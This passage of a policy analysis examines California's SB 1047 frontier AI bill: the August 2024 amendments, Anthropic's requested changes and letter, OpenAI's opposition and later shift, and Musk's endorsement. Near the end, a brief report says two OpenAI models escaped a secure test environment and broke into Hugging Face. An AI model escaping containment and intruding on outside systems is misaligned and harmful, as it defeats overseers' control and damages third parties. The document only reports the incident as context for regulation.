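| Pricing rules | Anthropic | Uniform public prices for computing power and model access | Deleted | Met |
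| Cloud identity checks | Anthropic, trade associations | Required | Required, though firms may give corporate contact details | Refused |
| Incident reports | Anthropic | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Refused |
| Whistleblower scope | Anthropic | Rule-breaking, or unreasonable risk from any model | The same | Refused |
| Contractors | Anthropic | Each contractor runs its own complaints channel | The developer's channel serves contractors' staff | Partly met |
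| Fine-tuning threshold | Anthropic, a16z | 3 × 10^25 operations | The same, plus a cost above $10 million | Partly met |
| Repeatable tests | Anthropic | Described in the SSP before training | Recorded before use or release, where reasonably possible | Partly met |
| Outside testers | Anthropic | Developer must assess the model before any use | Evaluation may come first | Met |
| Critical harm | Anthropic | Open-ended last category; no military exclusion | Category stays; exemption where the rules conflict with a federal contract | Partly met |
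| Filing of the SSP | Anthropic, trade associations | Full copy to the Division | Redacted copy to the public and the Attorney General; full copy on request | Partly met |
| Deletion of a model | Anthropic | A court may order it | No mention of deletion or of "full securing" | Partly met |
| Duties over altered copies | Meta, Mozilla, trade associations | The original developer keeps them | The same | Refused |
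| Scope based on computing power and cost | Trade associations | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Audits | No request from Anthropic | From 2028 | From 2026 | Stricter |

Anthropic had made requests on fifteen of these subjects. Legislators granted four of the requests in full, granted eight in part and refused three. Of the six changes Anthropic presented as its main ones, legislators granted two in full (the SSP's role in liability and the removal of the pricing rules), granted two in part and refused two.

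### Fines and court orders before harm

The July text let the Attorney General seek a fine for any violation from 2026 onwards, even if nobody had suffered harm. But a judge could order a developer to modify, shut down or delete a model only if the model had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. In August, legislators applied that condition to fines instead of court orders.

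Suppose a developer spends $200 million on computing power for a model and writes an SSP with hardly any tests in it. No one has been harmed, and no threat is imminent. Under the July text, the Attorney General could have sought a fine of up to $20 million, but the clause on court orders would not have let a judge make the company test the model properly. Under the August text, the company would have faced no fine, but the Attorney General could have asked a judge to order better tests, or to block the model's release until the company had done them, and could have recovered the state's legal costs.

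Descriptions written at the time missed this exchange. WebJosh said that companies would now be liable only for real harm or imminent danger, which was true of fines but not of court orders. In its August letter to Governor Newsom, Anthropic complained that the Attorney General "retains" broad authority to seek injunctions before harm occurs, although the July text had mostly not granted that authority.

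Ordering a developer to fix a weak safety plan probably protects the public more than fining it. But a developer that expects no fine loses little by waiting for the Attorney General to notice the problem, so the August text gave companies less reason to comply unprompted. The bill's effectiveness would have depended heavily on how closely the Attorney General's staff read the safety plans and audit reports.

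The August text also did less than Anthropic's proposal to make companies honest about their safety and security protocols (SSPs). Anthropic had wanted the state to be able to act against a company that published no SSP or lied about it, before any harm occurred. Under the amended bill, the state could not have fined such a company unless the violation caused harm or created an imminent threat. The bill banned misleading statements about an SSP only if they already broke another state law.

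The same gap affected the perjury clause. Tech Policy Press said the change replaced criminal penalties with civil ones, but the final text set no separate fine for a false statement of compliance. If an officer had lied to the Attorney General about a model that had caused no harm, the company could have faced a court order under the bill and perhaps penalties under other laws.

### The new state bodies and the stricter clauses

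Legislators removed the Frontier Model Division from the bill but kept the board that would have supervised it. They enlarged the board from five to nine members and reserved seats for experts in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of infrastructure. They gave GovOps the job of issuing guidance for developers and reviewing the computing thresholds each year. They also let GovOps issue binding rules for audits, on which the Division could only have offered guidance.

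The August amendments also removed some of the Division's other tasks, including charging developers fees, publishing anonymised incident reports, advising on AI emergencies and consulting a committee on open-source AI. The public would therefore have learned less about incidents under the August text. But it would have seen redacted SSPs and audit reports, while the July text provided only for summaries of the developers' certifications.

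Legislators let GovOps raise or lower the computing thresholds, although Anthropic had asked for increases only. The Division had been told to set the thresholds to target models with the "greatest" risk of critical harm, but GovOps was told to target the wider group with "significant" risk.

Three other changes made the bill stricter. Audits would have begun two years earlier. The ban on using a model that posed an unreasonable risk, which in July covered commercial and public use, now also covered use inside the company, so a developer could have broken the law by using such a model to work on its own software, even without releasing it. Finally, the July text excluded harm from any information that was publicly accessible elsewhere, which might have included an obscure technical paper, while the August text excluded only harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find.

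Cloud providers still had to check their large customers, but the fines for failing to do so fell sharply. Read literally, the July formula allowed a fine of up to 10 percent of the cost of training the model, or $10 million for a model at the bill's minimum training cost. The August text capped the fine for a first violation at $50,000. Unlike the fines on developers, this fine did not depend on harm or an imminent threat.

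Under the August amendments, employees could still report everything the July text had allowed. Legislators replaced the percentage fines for companies that punished these employees with the much smaller civil penalty in the state's Labor Code. They also required officials to remove confidential information before publishing an employee's complaint, which addressed part of Anthropic's concern about leaked trade secrets.

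Legislators reached a sensible compromise on testing between the July text and Anthropic's wish for less detail in advance. The company had to describe the testing procedure in its SSP before training began, and record the details of the actual tests before using or releasing the model.

### A worked example of the fine-tuning rule

Anthropic had proposed that fine-tuning should create a new covered model at $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. Legislators adopted the $10 million threshold but not the 10 percent alternative, and they kept the July threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. A firm would have become the developer of a new covered model only if its fine-tuning met both the cost and computing thresholds.

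Under Anthropic's rule, the threshold for fine-tuning a model that cost $400 million to train would have been 10 percent of that cost, or $40 million. A firm that spent $15 million on fine-tuning the model would have fallen below the threshold and had none of a developer's duties.

The firm's $15 million in spending exceeds the August text's $10 million threshold, but the bill also set a minimum amount of computing power. The newsletter Understanding AI estimated that 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million. At that price, $15 million buys about 1.5 × 10^25 operations, half of what the bill required. The firm therefore would not have become a developer, and the original developer would have kept its duties towards the altered model.

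If the price of computing halved, the same $15 million would buy 3 × 10^25 operations, and the firm would become a developer under the August text. It would need its own SSP, a yearly audit and a signed statement for the Attorney General. If it then broke the rules and caused harm, its first fine could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. That would be $1.5 million if only the fine-tuning counts, or $41.5 million if the original training also counts. The smaller figure fits the wording better because the bill treated the fine-tuning as the new model's "initial training".

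The next table shows whether a firm would have become the developer of a new covered model under each version. In every row the original model cost $400 million.

| Money spent on fine-tuning | Operations it buys | 3 July text | Anthropic's proposal | 22 August text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15 million at 2024 prices | 1.5 × 10^25 | No | No | No |
| $15 million after prices halve | 3 × 10^25 | Yes | No | Yes |
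| $5 million after prices fall to a sixth | 3 × 10^25 | Yes | No | No |

The $10 million minimum made no difference at 2024 prices, since a firm would have had to spend about $30 million to reach the computing threshold. It would have protected small firms once prices fell by two-thirds, unless GovOps had changed the computing threshold by then. Anthropic's rule would have done more for firms that fine-tune very expensive models, but the original developers, including Anthropic, would have remained responsible for a larger number of altered copies.

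### Amodei's letter to the governor

On 15 August, Anthropic said it would review the new wording as it became available. On 21 August, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Newsom. In the letter, Anthropic (2024) called the bill "substantially improved" and said its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was "not certain of this". Amodei wrote the letter a day before the last round of amendments, but all its complaints also apply to the final text.

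Based on Anthropic's work with experts in biological defence and cybersecurity, Amodei expected AI systems to become open to serious misuse within perhaps one to three years. Anthropic thought a company like itself could manage the burden of the amended bill, and was much less worried than before that the bill would hold back innovation. The letter then described three benefits.

Several developers had adopted plans like the safety and security protocol the bill required, but others had none or had been vague, and nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its plan or its test results. Anthropic saw "very little downside" in requiring every developer to have a plan and describe it truthfully. The requirement is useful, but only if someone checks that developers comply. Because the amended bill no longer allowed fines before harm occurred, the remaining checks were audits,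 court orders and reports by employees, and Anthropic had reservations about all three.

The amended bill made the quality of a company's safety and security protocol relevant to whether it had taken reasonable care. Anthropic expected this to encourage effective plans and to make clear that a developer may share responsibility when someone else misuses its model in a foreseeable way. The clause was central to the company's July proposal, and legislators adopted it almost as Anthropic had written it. However, they put it in the section on lawsuits by the Attorney General. A court hearing a claim by victims could have used it as a guide, but the bill did not require this.

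Anthropic argued that companies would invest more in learning how to measure and reduce risks if a court might later examine their efforts. The clause on reasonable care supports this argument, because a court would have compared each developer's plan with those of companies with similar models. A developer that fell behind its rivals in testing would have weakened its defence. The comparison would have given less incentive to a company already ahead.

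Amodei's main worry about audits was that several clauses together could give GovOps some of the influence that Anthropic had not wanted the Frontier Model Division to have. GovOps would issue optional guidance on SSPs and binding rules for auditors, who would have to judge whether a company had complied with the whole bill, including its duty of reasonable care. An auditor might therefore treat the optional guidance as the measure of compliance.

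Anthropic did not expect this to happen, but found the wording ambiguous enough to raise the concern. The bill gave companies some protection because they would not have had to adopt the auditor's recommendations. But they would have had to undergo the audit and publish the report, and a finding of non-compliance would have given the Attorney General a reason to go to court. Amodei acknowledged that good implementation could produce clear standards and a competent auditing profession. But until the binding rules appeared, auditors would have had to interpret "reasonable care" largely on their own.

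Amodei called injunctive relief "a vector for overreach" and objected that the Attorney General could use it to enforce the entire bill before any harm had occurred. A court order that delays a major release could cost a company more than a fine. But a judge would have had to approve the order, and without the power to seek one before harm occurred, the state would have had almost no means of enforcing the safety plans that Anthropic listed as the bill's first benefit. A narrower request, to limit such early orders to cases of missing plans, false statements and imminent dangers, would have matched the company's July proposal.

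The letter briefly addressed three provisions that legislators had refused to change as Anthropic asked: identity checks by cloud providers, the 72-hour deadline, and the scope of whistleblower protection, which Anthropic still considered open to abuse. Anthropic thought these provisions would probably be manageable if the state applied them with restraint, and it asked the government to keep to catastrophic risks and not use the bill for unrelated goals.

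Amodei also advised the governor that, whether or not the bill became law, California should require transparency about safety plans, give companies a reason to make those plans effective, and avoid needless burdens. He warned that if the state required only transparency, companies could publish very weak plans and risk only public disapproval. To add pressure, he suggested stronger liability, private regulators with an incentive to prevent catastrophes, or insurance rules. He doubted that Congress would act in time.

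In the letter, Amodei thought that detailed rules might make sense in as little as two to three years, once the industry had established best practices, but that serious misuse might be possible in as little as one. If both estimates were right, the danger could arrive before anyone knew what the rules should contain. Anthropic used this uncertainty to argue for flexible regulation, but it equally supports letting the state intervene early against a plainly inadequate plan.

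### Whether the letter was an endorsement

Anthropic did not endorse the bill, though newspapers disagreed on whether it had. Unlike the July letter, the August one gave no position in its heading. Amodei did not write that Anthropic supported SB 1047 or ask Newsom to sign it. He wrote that the letter was meant to help inform the governor's decision, and he discussed what California should do "regardless of whether or not SB 1047 is adopted".

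Nor had Anthropic broken a promise, since its July commitment depended on the whole list and legislators had refused three requests outright.

The letter was nevertheless favourable. The governor could have cited Anthropic's view that the bill was affordable and probably worth its costs as a reason to sign, or its doubts about audits and injunctions as a reason to veto. A formal endorsement would have been harder to use in support of a veto.

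### Whether Anthropic improved the bill or weakened it

Supporters of Anthropic's role could say that it had made a contested bill workable, since legislators had used many of its proposals. Christian Grose, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Los Angeles Times that some of the changes might make the bill more likely to pass.

On the less flattering account, Anthropic used its reputation for caution to remove the state's power to fine careless companies, then withheld the endorsement expected in return. The newspaper noted that some people thought the amendments weakened the bill.

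Most of the changes Anthropic won did little harm to safety. The pricing rules had no clear connection to catastrophic risk. The perjury clause had frightened people who were not at risk from it, and the permission for outside testing removed an obstacle to safety work. Losing the power to impose fines before harm occurred was more serious, and Anthropic bears some responsibility for that, because its main request was to narrow enforcement before harm. But legislators refused to go as far as Anthropic wanted. They kept early court orders and moved the audits earlier, so the final bill gave the state considerably more power to prevent a disaster than Anthropic's version would have.

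It is unclear whether the bill needed the amendments to pass. The earlier versions had won every vote comfortably, and the final one received 48 votes in the Assembly, seven more than it needed. The changes may have prevented defections, but they did not win over the bill's prominent opponents. On the day the committee passed the amended bill, eight Democratic members of Congress from California, including Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, asked Newsom to veto it.

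Anthropic did withhold its support, but that is a weak criticism of a company that had stated its conditions in advance. A fairer criticism is that it set too many conditions. Anthropic asked for a 15-day reporting deadline and narrower whistleblower protection as well as the changes that mattered most to its argument, which made it unlikely that legislators would meet every condition. In its August letter, Anthropic also criticised the bill's supporters for underrating the problem of unnecessary burdens "until very late in the process", a remark that could only help the bill's opponents. No one can know whether a clear endorsement would have changed Newsom's decision.

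Russell Wald, deputy director of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI, took neither side. In a statement to the Los Angeles Times, Wald called the changes "more about optics than substance" and said they were designed to appease a couple of leading companies without addressing the concerns of universities and open-source developers. The new conditions on fines were substantial, but Wald was right about open source. Developers of open-weight models still had duties concerning altered copies of their models, and they lost the advisory committee that the July text had offered them.

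### Why Google, Meta and the trade associations did not move

The amendments did not resolve Meta's central objection, that developers would be responsible for altered copies of their open-weight models. The August text still required the original developer to consider and guard against what others might do to its model. The new $10 million minimum helped firms that fine-tuned a model, not the company that released it. It could even have hurt Meta, because it made it harder for a firm that altered a model to become its developer, so the original developer might have remained responsible for longer. Much would have depended on how a court read the badly drafted definition of altered copies.

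The week before the committee vote, Kevin McKinley, Meta's state policy manager, told the Los Angeles Times that Meta agreed with Wiener's goals but worried about innovation, especially in open source, and called SB 1047 "a really hard bill to red line and fix". The remark was reasonable from Meta's point of view, since an amendment that removed all responsibility for altered copies would have exempted much of the danger that the bill was meant to reduce. Meta declined to discuss the amendments when they appeared.

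The trade associations objected to the bill's whole approach. In its alert to Assembly members before their vote, the California Chamber of Commerce acknowledged recent changes on perjury and the timing of training, but wrote that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could repair the bill. The coalition wanted a national policy and rejected any definition based on computing power and cost, because a cheap, efficient model might be dangerous while an expensive one was safe. That is a fair criticism of the threshold, but the coalition did not propose a test of dangerous capabilities to replace it, and its members would be unlikely to have welcomed a bill that also covered cheaper models.

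Legislators had responded to the fear that California's rules would clash with federal ones. The August text required GovOps's guidance and audit rules to be consistent with those of NIST and the U.S. AI Safety Institute, and it did not apply where federal law preempted it. In its alert, the Chamber praised the federal institute's draft guidance without mentioning that the bill now deferred to the institute. The Chamber also predicted a "potentially devastating impact" on the AI industry, while Senator Wiener's office called the bill a "light touch" measure after the Assembly vote. Yearly audits and reports within 72 hours are more than a light touch, but they would have applied to only a few very large developers.

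The amendments also did little to address Google's warning that the bill would make California an unattractive place to develop and sell AI. Google would still have faced audits, court orders and lawsuits by the state, and as a cloud provider it would have had to check its largest customers. The amendments lowered the fines for failing to do so, but that mattered little to a company of Google's size.

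Neither Google nor Meta had promised to support the bill in return for particular changes, so legislators had no agreed set of amendments that would win their support. By late August, a veto could also have given both companies what they wanted by removing every duty that the amendments had left in place. Newsom had not said whether he would veto the bill.

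## OpenAI's letter of opposition

OpenAI sent its letter on SB 1047 later in the summer than Meta or Anthropic. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote to Senator Wiener on 21 August 2024 and put the word "OPPOSE" in the heading. OpenAI (2024) argued that regulating frontier models was a job for the federal government. Kwon did not propose any amendments.

Legislators published the amended bill two days before OpenAI sent its letter, and the Assembly passed it a week after. The committees had finished their work, which left little time to negotiate wording. Kwon sent copies to Governor Newsom, the leader of the Senate and the members of the Assembly, so he probably had the coming votes and a possible veto in mind. On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

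Kwon thanked Wiener's staff for several months of discussions, which had begun well before August. OpenAI still opposed the bill after the August amendments removed the perjury clause and the Frontier Model Division. Kwon was evidently responding to the amended text, because he objected to the bill "as currently written" and named the Board of Frontier Models, which the amendments had kept.

### Kwon's arguments for federal regulation

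Kwon first discussed the risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. He called these national security matters and objected that SB 1047 would address them through safety and security protocols (SSPs) enforced by the state. He argued that the work belonged to federal bodies, which had the technical knowledge and could handle a crisis involving other countries. These bodies included the White House science office, the National Security Council, the Commerce Department, and the defence and intelligence agencies.

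This is the strongest part of the letter. To judge whether a model gives real help in making a biological weapon, an evaluator may need classified knowledge about such weapons, and a state attorney general has little access to it. SB 1047 reduced this problem by leaving the tests to developers and requiring the state's guidance to be consistent with that of the federal institutes. California would mainly have had to check whether a company had taken reasonable care, as state courts already do in technical fields such as medicine. But in a case about a weapon, some of the most important evidence might have been classified, and a state court might have been unable to obtain it.

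The argument is weaker for the bill's other critical harms. A cyberattack that shuts down a city's water supply is a national security matter but also an emergency for the state, which has its own duty to protect residents.

Kwon next warned that states would compete with the federal government for scarce experts and weaken federal agencies. California's own demand would probably have been small. Amendments had just removed the Frontier Model Division from the bill and left only three of its tasks to the Government Operations Agency (GovOps). *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains that the division was removed because critics feared too much institutional overhead. The yearly outside audits might have needed more specialists than GovOps did, but Kwon did not mention them. AI companies were also hiring the same experts, usually at much higher pay than any government could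 offer. The warning would have been stronger if many states had set up their own agencies.

His third argument was that a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation, while one set of federal rules would help the United States compete with China and shape global standards. Following different rules in different states does raise companies' costs, but in August 2024 no other state had a law on catastrophic risks from frontier models. The risk was that other states would later pass versions with different duties.

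Kwon accepted that states could legislate on other AI subjects, such as deepfakes and bias in hiring. Differing state laws on those subjects would affect far more companies, because thousands of employers use hiring software and only a handful of companies train frontier models. The cost of differing laws therefore cannot explain why OpenAI opposed state regulation of frontier safety in particular, and Kwon's case for treating it differently depended on his argument about national security.

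He also pointed out that questions about open and closed models involve export controls and investment rules, which the federal government manages. He compared AI with the telephone and the internet, and wrote that the federal government was the main regulator of both. That is only partly accurate, because states have regulated local telephone service for more than a century. In 2018, after federal regulators repealed their net neutrality rules, California passed its own net neutrality law, also written by Wiener. A federal appeals court let it stand in 2022.

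### The federal measures that OpenAI named

Kwon listed several federal and international measures as evidence that the federal government was already dealing with AI's risks. The table shows what each measure did or would have done, and what became of it.

| Measure | Content | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Companies' voluntary promises on testing, security and public reporting | Congress never made them binding |
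| President Biden's executive order, October 2023 | Developers had to report large training runs and the results of safety tests to the government | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Bletchley Declaration, G7 Hiroshima Process and Seoul Declaration, 2023–2024 | International statements and a voluntary code for developers | Remained non-binding; the United States declined to sign the statement of the next summit, in Paris in February 2025 |
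| Future of AI Innovation Act | A basis in law for the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a federal body that tested models with companies' consent | Lapsed in January 2025 when that Congress ended; the institute survived under a new name |
| CREATE AI Act | Computing power and data for researchers | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| National Science Foundation AI Education Act | Training for AI workers and students | Lapsed in January 2025 |

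The executive order was the only item on the list that placed binding duties on frontier developers. It required them to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same computing threshold as SB 1047, but did not prohibit them from releasing a dangerous model.

Kwon wrote that OpenAI had "signed on to" the executive order, which he said included voluntary commitments. This was a mistake, since companies do not sign executive orders. OpenAI had signed the separate White House commitments three months before the order, as Kwon explained earlier in the letter. The difference matters because a company can abandon a voluntary commitment without breaking the law.

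A president can also cancel an executive order without Congress's approval, and when Kwon wrote the letter, the Republican Party had already promised in its 2024 platform to repeal this one.

Kwon wrote that lawmakers had presented bills "to regulate frontier AI models", but none of the three he listed would have required a developer to test a model or publish a safety plan, even if Congress had passed them. The Future of AI Innovation Act came closest, because it would have strengthened the institute that evaluated models. The CREATE AI Act resembled SB 1047's own proposal for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, which Kwon did not discuss.

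### Wiener's reply

Senator Scott Wiener responded the same day. In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), he said the letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill". He added that OpenAI appeared to accept the bill's core duties, testing a model before release and being able to shut it down, as reasonable and practicable.

Kwon objected to the bill's use of safety and security protocols to address weapons risks, its enforcement by the Attorney General and its creation of the Board of Frontier Models. He objected to all three because a state would be in charge. He did not claim that developers would be unable to write the protocols or that the board had the wrong members.

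Wiener was right that the letter lacked the kind of criticism other companies had made. Meta had complained about missing benchmarks and altered copies of open-weight models, and Anthropic had listed changes on fifteen subjects. Kwon did not say that any duty was unworkable, and he wrote nothing about the reasonable care standard, the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, the size of the fines or whistleblower protections.

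Wiener went too far, though, when he treated the lack of detailed objections as agreement. Kwon had written that OpenAI supported "the intent behind some of its provisions", above all the aim of safe development and deployment. A company can share a bill's aim and still think its requirements are badly designed. It may also leave out detailed objections because it hopes to defeat the whole bill rather than improve it.

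Wiener's stronger argument was that OpenAI had repeatedly promised to carry out safety evaluations. The company had signed the White House and Seoul commitments, so it would have been awkward for Kwon to call the bill's testing duty impossible. OpenAI could oppose the bill on grounds of federal authority without going back on those promises.

The letter also left Wiener with little to negotiate over, because California would still have been the regulator if he had changed a deadline or a threshold. One possible compromise was a clause that let developers meet the state's requirements by meeting an equivalent federal standard. Kwon did not suggest one for SB 1047, but OpenAI asked Newsom for such an arrangement a year later, in a letter from its chief global affairs officer (Lehane, 2025).

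On national security, Wiener cited endorsements from Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defence responsible for nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes. Shanahan praised the bill for picking up where the White House executive order left off. The endorsements show that some experts saw a useful role for a state, but the federal government could still have had more expertise, as Kwon argued.

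### Whether companies could have escaped the bill by leaving

Kwon predicted that SB 1047 would "lead California's world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". He also quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren's warning that companies might incorporate elsewhere or keep their models out of California. Wiener called this a "tired argument" and repeated that the bill applied to any company doing business in California.

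Incorporating outside California would not have exempted a developer from SB 1047, because its duties under the bill did not depend on where it was registered. OpenAI, like many American companies with offices elsewhere, was already registered in Delaware.

Moving the work itself might have made a small difference because, as a16z had pointed out, the bill's text lacked Wiener's condition about doing business in California, and courts presume that state laws do not apply outside the state. If OpenAI had moved its headquarters to Texas, trained its next model there and continued to sell ChatGPT to Californians, it could have argued that California had no power over the steps it took before training, such as protecting the model against theft. Its argument against the ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm would have been much weaker, because it would have been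 offering the model to people in California.

To avoid that ban, OpenAI would probably have had to stop serving California as well, at great cost to its business. Lofgren's warning that companies might withhold models was therefore more plausible than the idea that they could escape the ban by moving. A developer that withheld its model from Californians could have kept its offices in San Francisco, so the bill gave it no reason to move as well.

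Kwon's prediction that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California is harder to understand. The bill placed its duties on companies, so an engineer who left for a frontier developer in Seattle would have worked under the same rules if that developer sold its models in California. Most entrepreneurs would never have trained a model expensive enough for the bill to cover. Some engineers might still have followed employers who left the state for symbolic or political reasons, but Kwon offered no evidence that employers planned to leave.

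Bloomberg News, which obtained the letter, also reported that OpenAI had paused discussions about expanding its San Francisco offices because of uncertainty over regulation in California (republished by NDTV as *OpenAI Says California's Controversial AI Bill Will Hurt Innovation*, 2024). The claim came from one anonymous person familiar with the company's property plans. Such a pause can reflect a real concern, but it is also an easy way to put pressure on a governor.

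Hoodline (2025) reported that OpenAI added 315,000 square feet in 2024 in San Francisco's Mission Bay district, where it had already subleased 486,600 square feet from Uber. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September, so the expansion cannot show what OpenAI would have done under the bill. Still, the company had a large investment in the city, and leaving would have brought it little legal benefit.

### What Congress had done and has done since

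Wiener agreed with OpenAI that Congress would ideally regulate frontier models, but they disagreed about what California should do until then. In August 2024 no federal statute required developers to test frontier models for catastrophic risks, and the bills Kwon named would not have created that duty. Wiener thought Congress was unlikely to act, and said that if California had applied OpenAI's reasoning to data privacy, its residents would have had no protection.

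SB 1047 would also have given way to any federal law that preempted it. Developers would have had to comply with a state system only briefly if Congress had acted within a year, and California would have had rules in the meantime if Congress had taken many years. The federal argument is therefore a weak reason to reject the bill outright. It still has some merit, because developers would have had to prepare for two systems, and Congress might have passed a law that added to California's rules without replacing them.

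The next two years supported Wiener's forecast. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, drafted an AI bill that would have blocked state laws for three years. One safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). By mid-September Congress was still far from an agreement and President Trump remained opposed to regulation (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). Two weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that senators from the two parties might not introduce a joint bill before the November election.

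The federal executive did more than Congress. The U.S. AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and by July 2026 the Trump administration was preparing a framework for testing how well the most capable models could carry out cyberattacks. This partly supports Kwon's view that the best evaluators would be federal. But federal experts could have tested the same models even if SB 1047 had become law, and the bill would have required developers to consider the federal institute's guidance.

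OpenAI later changed its view of what states should do. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, published in July 2026, Lehane (2026) wrote that a national law would be best but that, without one, states could create a national standard in practice by passing matching laws. He called this "reverse federalism" and praised California, New York and Illinois for their frontier safety laws. He wanted such laws to require published safety frameworks with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents and independent audits, and SB 1047 had included a version of all three.

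Lehane kept part of Kwon's argument. He opposed asking states to manage major national security risks or carry out highly technical reviews, because federal experts had more resources and access to classified systems. He also warned that differing state laws would divert money from safety work, especially at small companies. In 2024 OpenAI had wanted states not to regulate frontier safety, but by 2026 it accepted state rules if they were similar to one another and left the most sensitive testing to the federal government.

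A month after Lehane's article, OpenAI asked California for stricter rules than the state already had. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that two of the company's models had escaped a secure test environment in July and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI wanted the state to require companies to monitor models for such behaviour during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. SB 1047 would have required developers to put cybersecurity protections in place before training began.

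### Sam Altman's call for federal licences

Critics of the letter recalled OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. When Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked how he would regulate AI, Altman said he would form a new agency to license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to take a licence away, as Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* reported.

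His written evidence was clear that safety rules were needed but more cautious about how to impose them. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) called it vital that companies working on the most powerful models follow safety requirements, including testing the models internally and externally before release and publishing the results. He suggested that the government consider licences or registration for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capability. He also wanted a wide range of experts to keep the safety standards up to date.

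A licensing agency would have had more power over OpenAI than SB 1047 would have given California. The agency could have refused permission for a model, and the company would have had to wait or appeal. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General would have had to persuade a judge to stop a release.

| | Altman's 2023 proposal | SB 1047, final text | Bills named in Kwon's letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Federal government | California | None for frontier developers |
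| Permission before release | Yes, under a licensing system | No | No |
| Compulsory testing before release | Yes | Yes | No |
| Outside checks | External testing | Yearly audits | Voluntary testing |
| Models covered | Above a threshold of capability | Above thresholds of computing power and cost | No threshold |

OpenAI could reasonably deny contradicting itself. Altman had addressed his proposals to the U.S. government and had not asked states to license anything. Someone can support strict federal safety rules for aircraft and still oppose a separate aviation regulator in each state. Kwon's letter repeated the company's support for federal regulation, and OpenAI later said its critics had mischaracterised its position.

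Critics were more interested in the effect of that position. Two former employees, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, found the company's opposition disappointing but not surprising, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI gets called out for opposing a proposed AI safety bill*. Fifteen months after Altman's testimony, Congress was not close to creating the federal licensing agency, and California was about to vote on binding rules milder than a licence. By opposing those rules, OpenAI helped keep the testing that Altman had called vital from being required by law.

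Altman and Kwon also asked the federal government for different things. In his testimony, Altman had proposed compulsory testing and some form of licence or registration. Kwon asked in his letter for a "clear federal framework" but did not mention licences or say which duties it should impose on OpenAI. Kwon was writing about a state bill, so the omission does not prove that OpenAI had abandoned Altman's proposal. But if OpenAI still wanted Congress to adopt it, the letter was an obvious place to say so, and a firm commitment to equivalent federal duties would have made the company's objection to California's role more convincing.

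## Elon Musk's endorsement

On 26 August 2024, five days after OpenAI's letter and two days before the Assembly vote, Elon Musk wrote on X that California "should probably pass" SB 1047. His company xAI, which he founded in 2023, trains the Grok models and competes with OpenAI. Ghaffary (2024), in *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing ‘severe harm’*, called his support unexpected.

### What Musk wrote

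Musk called the decision "a tough call" that would "make some people upset". TRT World's *Elon Musk urges California to pass bill requiring safety tests* (2024) quotes the one reason he gave, that for over 20 years he had advocated regulating AI like any other product or technology that is "a potential risk to the public".

Musk's comparison supports regulation in general more than it supports SB 1047. Of his own companies, Tesla certifies that its cars meet federal safety standards and does not need approval for each model, while SpaceX needs a federal licence to launch a rocket. SB 1047 was closer to the rules for cars, since it required no licence. But the rules for both cars and rockets are federal, so the comparison does not address OpenAI's objection to a state law. Car safety rules also deal mainly with accidents, whereas much of the dispute over SB 1047 concerned deliberate misuse.

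Musk's post mattered because he was the first owner or chief executive of a frontier developer to call for the bill to pass, which made it harder to claim that the whole industry opposed it. He did not discuss any of the bill's clauses or ask for an amendment.

### xAI's position and its models

xAI itself seems to have taken no formal position. Musk posted from his personal account, and there is no known letter from the company like those from Anthropic and OpenAI. Ghaffary did not name xAI among the companies with lobbyists on the bill, but that list covered only critics, so the absence proves little. Some xAI employees signed a letter supporting the bill in September, as individuals.

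*Elon Musk unexpectedly offers support for California’s AI bill* (2024) noted that the bill would have applied to xAI despite Musk's pledge to leave California. In July he had said he would move the headquarters of SpaceX and X to Texas. A similar move by xAI would not have exempted it from the bill's rules on releasing models to Californians.

Grok 2, xAI's newest model in August 2024, was probably below the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations, but its successors could exceed it. Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk backs California's AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*, noted that xAI had just opened a large computing cluster in Memphis, Tennessee. Musk said that it contained 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations per second in the number format commonly used for training. The cluster's theoretical maximum was about 10^20 operations per second. At 40 percent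 of that speed, a realistic rate for a large training run, it would have reached 10^26 operations in about 29 days.

Using the whole cluster for 29 days at $2 per chip per hour, a plausible cloud rate at the time, would have cost about $140 million, above the bill's $100 million threshold.

xAI later dated the start of training for both Grok 3 and Grok 4 to about September 2024, without saying how much computing power either used. An analysis of SB 53, the narrower law that California passed in 2025, supports the estimate. The United States Studies Centre counted only three models that met that law's thresholds, which include the same 10^26 operations, and named xAI as one of the developers. Musk was therefore endorsing rules that would very probably have applied to his company's next models.

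### Why Musk may have supported the bill

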